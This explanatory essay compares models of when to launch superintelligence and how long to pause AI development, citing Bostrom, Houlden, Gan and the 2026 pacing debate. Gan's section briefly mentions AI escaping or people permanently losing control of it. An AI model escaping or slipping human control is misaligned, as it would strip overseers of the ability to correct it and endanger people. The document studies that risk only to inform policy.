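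The background risk depends on whose welfare counts. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, it is the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction. If that chance is 0.1 percent, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes 29 years. For someone who counts only living people, the background risk is the ordinary death rate, which is much higher, so the best time to launch is sooner, at a higher AI risk.

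In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting is worthwhile while

risk of extinction > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before AI, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk.

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5 percent, which is about three times too high for the next few years. The decision to wait another year depends on how many people will die in that year, so 0.75 percent is the better figure.

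The table applies Bostrom's formula with both death rates. The waits assume a starting risk of 20 percent.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch at (2.5% death rate) | Best wait | Launch at (0.75% death rate) | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None | 25% | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 12% | 11 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 6% | 11 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 3% | 9 years |
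| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 1% | 4 years |

In Bostrom's results, the best wait is usually less than ten years, and it is long only when the risk is very high and safety work is slow. With today's death rate, waits of about a decade become common. The death rate would rise during the wait as people now alive grew older, but even if it reached 1 percent, the best wait in the 10 percent row would be about nine years, compared with eight months at Bostrom's rate.

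Bostrom notes that an early launch is favored if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also if it is very slow, because waiting then reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add, while the prospect of a better life shortens the wait. This table again uses a starting risk of 20 percent and assumes that safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year.

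| | Best wait (2.5% death rate) | Best wait (0.75% death rate) |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 0.7 years | 11 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 14 years |
| 3%, and life after AI is a sixth better | 1.1 years | 9 years |
| 3%, and life after AI is twice as good | None | 2.4 years |

With γ = 2, unlimited wealth could add at most a sixth to a year's welfare. Bostrom finds that better lives make only a limited difference to the timing, but with today's death rate they make a large difference. When fewer people die during the wait, more of the loss from delay comes from the good years that everyone else misses. The case for hurrying then depends less on saving lives and more on whether life after AI would be twice as good.

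Houlden adds pauses to Jones's year-by-year model, which counts income but not longer lives. In one example, AI brings 30 percent growth at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. The largest gain is 3.27 percent of all future welfare, while some of the losses are around 0.4 percent.

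Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause. The longest he discusses lasts 13 years and cuts the yearly risk from 1 to 0.27 percent. In August 2025 he reported an error in this calculation. His code had sometimes returned a pause that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that are missing from the original table, so the table understates the case for pausing.

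### A pause once the system exists

The pace of safety research may change over time. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and develop theories. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress once they have the real system, because they can examine it directly and use it to help with the research. He expects about a year of fast progress after that, then several years at the pace from before superintelligence, and then very little progress.

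Under these assumptions, the best policy is often to pause for a few months to a few years between building the system and deploying it. In many cases Bostrom would also speed up development of the system, to reach the period of rapid progress sooner. The case for speeding up development is weaker than it looks, because these models also use his 2.5 percent death rate.

The best pause also depends on what else changes while people wait. If nearly superintelligent systems helped terrorists make biological weapons, waiting would become more dangerous. If ordinary medicine slowed aging, fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom imagines a treatment that cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI and lose fewer lives than they would in a ten-year wait today.

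The length of a fixed pause doesn't depend on what researchers learn during it, so Bostrom also models safety tests. The developers begin with no idea which of seven levels, from 1 to 99 percent, the risk is at. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk fails 20 percent of the time. Passing one test would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50 percent to about 20 percent, before counting any improvement from the safety work.

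The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing its tests and to wait if it keeps failing them. Such tests can expose a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Bostrom adds that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

He also warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to less careful countries, or into military programs with less public oversight. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended.

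A pause might also never end, because the people in charge could postpone the launch each time the date arrived. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who wants to swim but balks at the cold water. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new government powers and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months.

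### How much safety a year might buy

Gan works out what a regulator could promise without knowing how productive safety research is.

Gan models the period in which AI goes from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of AI, which would not necessarily kill everyone. AI companies divide their computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and making AI safer.

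The regulator promises to limit the chance of catastrophe to about 5 percent a month across three companies. It also promises that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival could catch up in about a year.

Without any safety research, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction about 17 months, within the 30-month deadline. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the reduction would take more than 30 months, and no regulator could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

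Companies also need computing power to develop AI, so a workable plan requires somewhat more productive research. In Gan's plan, all computing power goes to safety for the first year, during which the companies' computing power quadruples. They then develop AI at the original full speed, which now takes one-eighth of their computing power instead of half, leaving seven-eighths for safety.

This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At 69 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results do not show whether any plan would work.

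Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, but over five years they would lose only 13 percent of the value of AI services, because computing power and the quality of AI both grow so fast that the early years contribute little to the total. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, the companies could spend 7.5 months on safety before resuming development. They could also keep serving customers after that, and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent.

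A year's delay would be easy to justify if it lowered the risk of losing control of AI by 67 percentage points. Even if only one loss of control in ten led to extinction, extinction risk would fall by 6.7 points, about nine times the reduction needed to outweigh the deaths from the delay.

But Gan's inputs are judgments, mostly from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and an estimate that strict safety rules would lower that risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. For a pause to work that well, a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. The 8 percent result therefore follows from a guess about how productive safety research is.

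The plan also assumes that what people learn from early systems will still help protect them from later ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value as AI improved, the plan would work only with more productive safety research than Gan assumes.

Gan and Bostrom differ on when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, a year-long pause for safety work does the most good at the very beginning, lowering the risk from 75 to 15 percent. A much later start is better only if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves and earlier lessons also fade. In one such case the best start is in the tenth month, but it leaves a risk of 27 percent, only slightly below the 30 percent left by an immediate pause.

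In the main scenario, a pause in the final month or so would increase the risk, because a nearly finished system is dangerous while researchers study it. Bostrom's basic models assume that all the danger from AI comes at launch, so his late pause is a good idea only if developers can contain a finished system while they test it.

### Danger that grows with time or with progress

Gan credits Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner with separating risk that grows with time from risk that grows with progress. A powerful system might escape or help a criminal in any month it exists. Training a stronger system adds another risk, because nobody yet knows what it will do, and this risk may be the same whether the training takes three months or a year.

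Slower development spreads the same progress over more months. This adds to the risk that grows with time and leaves the other risk unchanged, so delay makes people safer only if they use the extra time to reduce risk. In Gan's scenario, if a regulator limited research on new AI so that the 18 months became 30, and safety research achieved nothing, the risk of catastrophe would rise by about 5 percentage points.

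A complete pause can have the opposite effect. If companies stopped for a year at the beginning, when their systems were still fairly harmless, the risk would fall by almost 5 points even if nobody learned anything. This is because their computing power would keep growing, so they would later pass through the most dangerous stages faster. This assumes that each step of progress is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. If it is more dangerous, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the benefit.

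### Why companies race

A company that slows down alone may not make anyone much safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies split the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

Beyond a certain number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects success to leave it worse off. One likely reason is that a company that held back would still be in danger from the other companies' AI. Giving every company more resources always brings AI sooner, but it can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the number of companies is below or above that threshold. A tax or a limit on chips could therefore reduce the danger in one industry and increase it in another. Mergers, binding commitments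 and a cautious public developer can also help in some cases.

### The dispute over pacing in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight." *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favorably. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race.

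On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law, including a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small." *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

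The next day, the AI Futures Project published a reply by one of its researchers, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

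Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much a year of safety research achieves. Amodei expects one or two years to achieve a great deal, while Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland concludes that the United States probably cannot make AI safe enough without an international agreement.

If rivals were not a concern, Amodei's optimism would justify a longer delay than he proposes. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and two years of work would halve it. At today's death rate and with no discounting, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of almost seven years. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after AI, the best wait is still about three and a half years. Amodei's case for a shorter slowdown therefore depends heavily on what rivals would do.

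Lifland also wants the risk at launch to be much lower than this formula requires. If safety work removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, lowering it from 20 to 1 percent would take 28 years. That delay would be too long for someone who counts only people now alive, but reasonable for someone who also counts future generations.

Lifland estimates that one of Amodei's measures, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If AI would have prevented every death, 18 to 26 million people would die in that time, and the delay would have to cut extinction risk by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to offset those deaths. Lifland thinks the waiting period is a good first step but wants a longer one.

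Anthropic has also acted on its own, putting off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and planning to try a 14-day waiting period, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but Lifland estimates that it gains the world only two or three days before dangerous AI arrives, because the company's other research continues. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks.

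People who oppose a pause often worry that AI development would never restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on a surge of investment. A pause would scare off investors, and progress would then depend on computer chips, which improve slowly. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and now may be the best chance to build it.

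In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks the risk of a very long halt is low, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters expect. She compares people who worry about this to a man on fire who refuses to be put out in case he can never get warm again.

Neither writer gives a probability that a pause would become permanent, but Bostrom's simplest model shows how high it could be before a pause stopped being worthwhile. Suppose a short pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 percent, and a successful launch would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Leaving aside deaths during the pause, the pause would be worthwhile if the chance of never restarting was below about 11 percent, or 29 percent with a 3 percent discount rate. Someone who expects AI only to make people richer has less reason to worry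 about a permanent pause. With γ = 2, 10 percent growth doesn't justify even a 10 percent risk, so never restarting would be better than launching.
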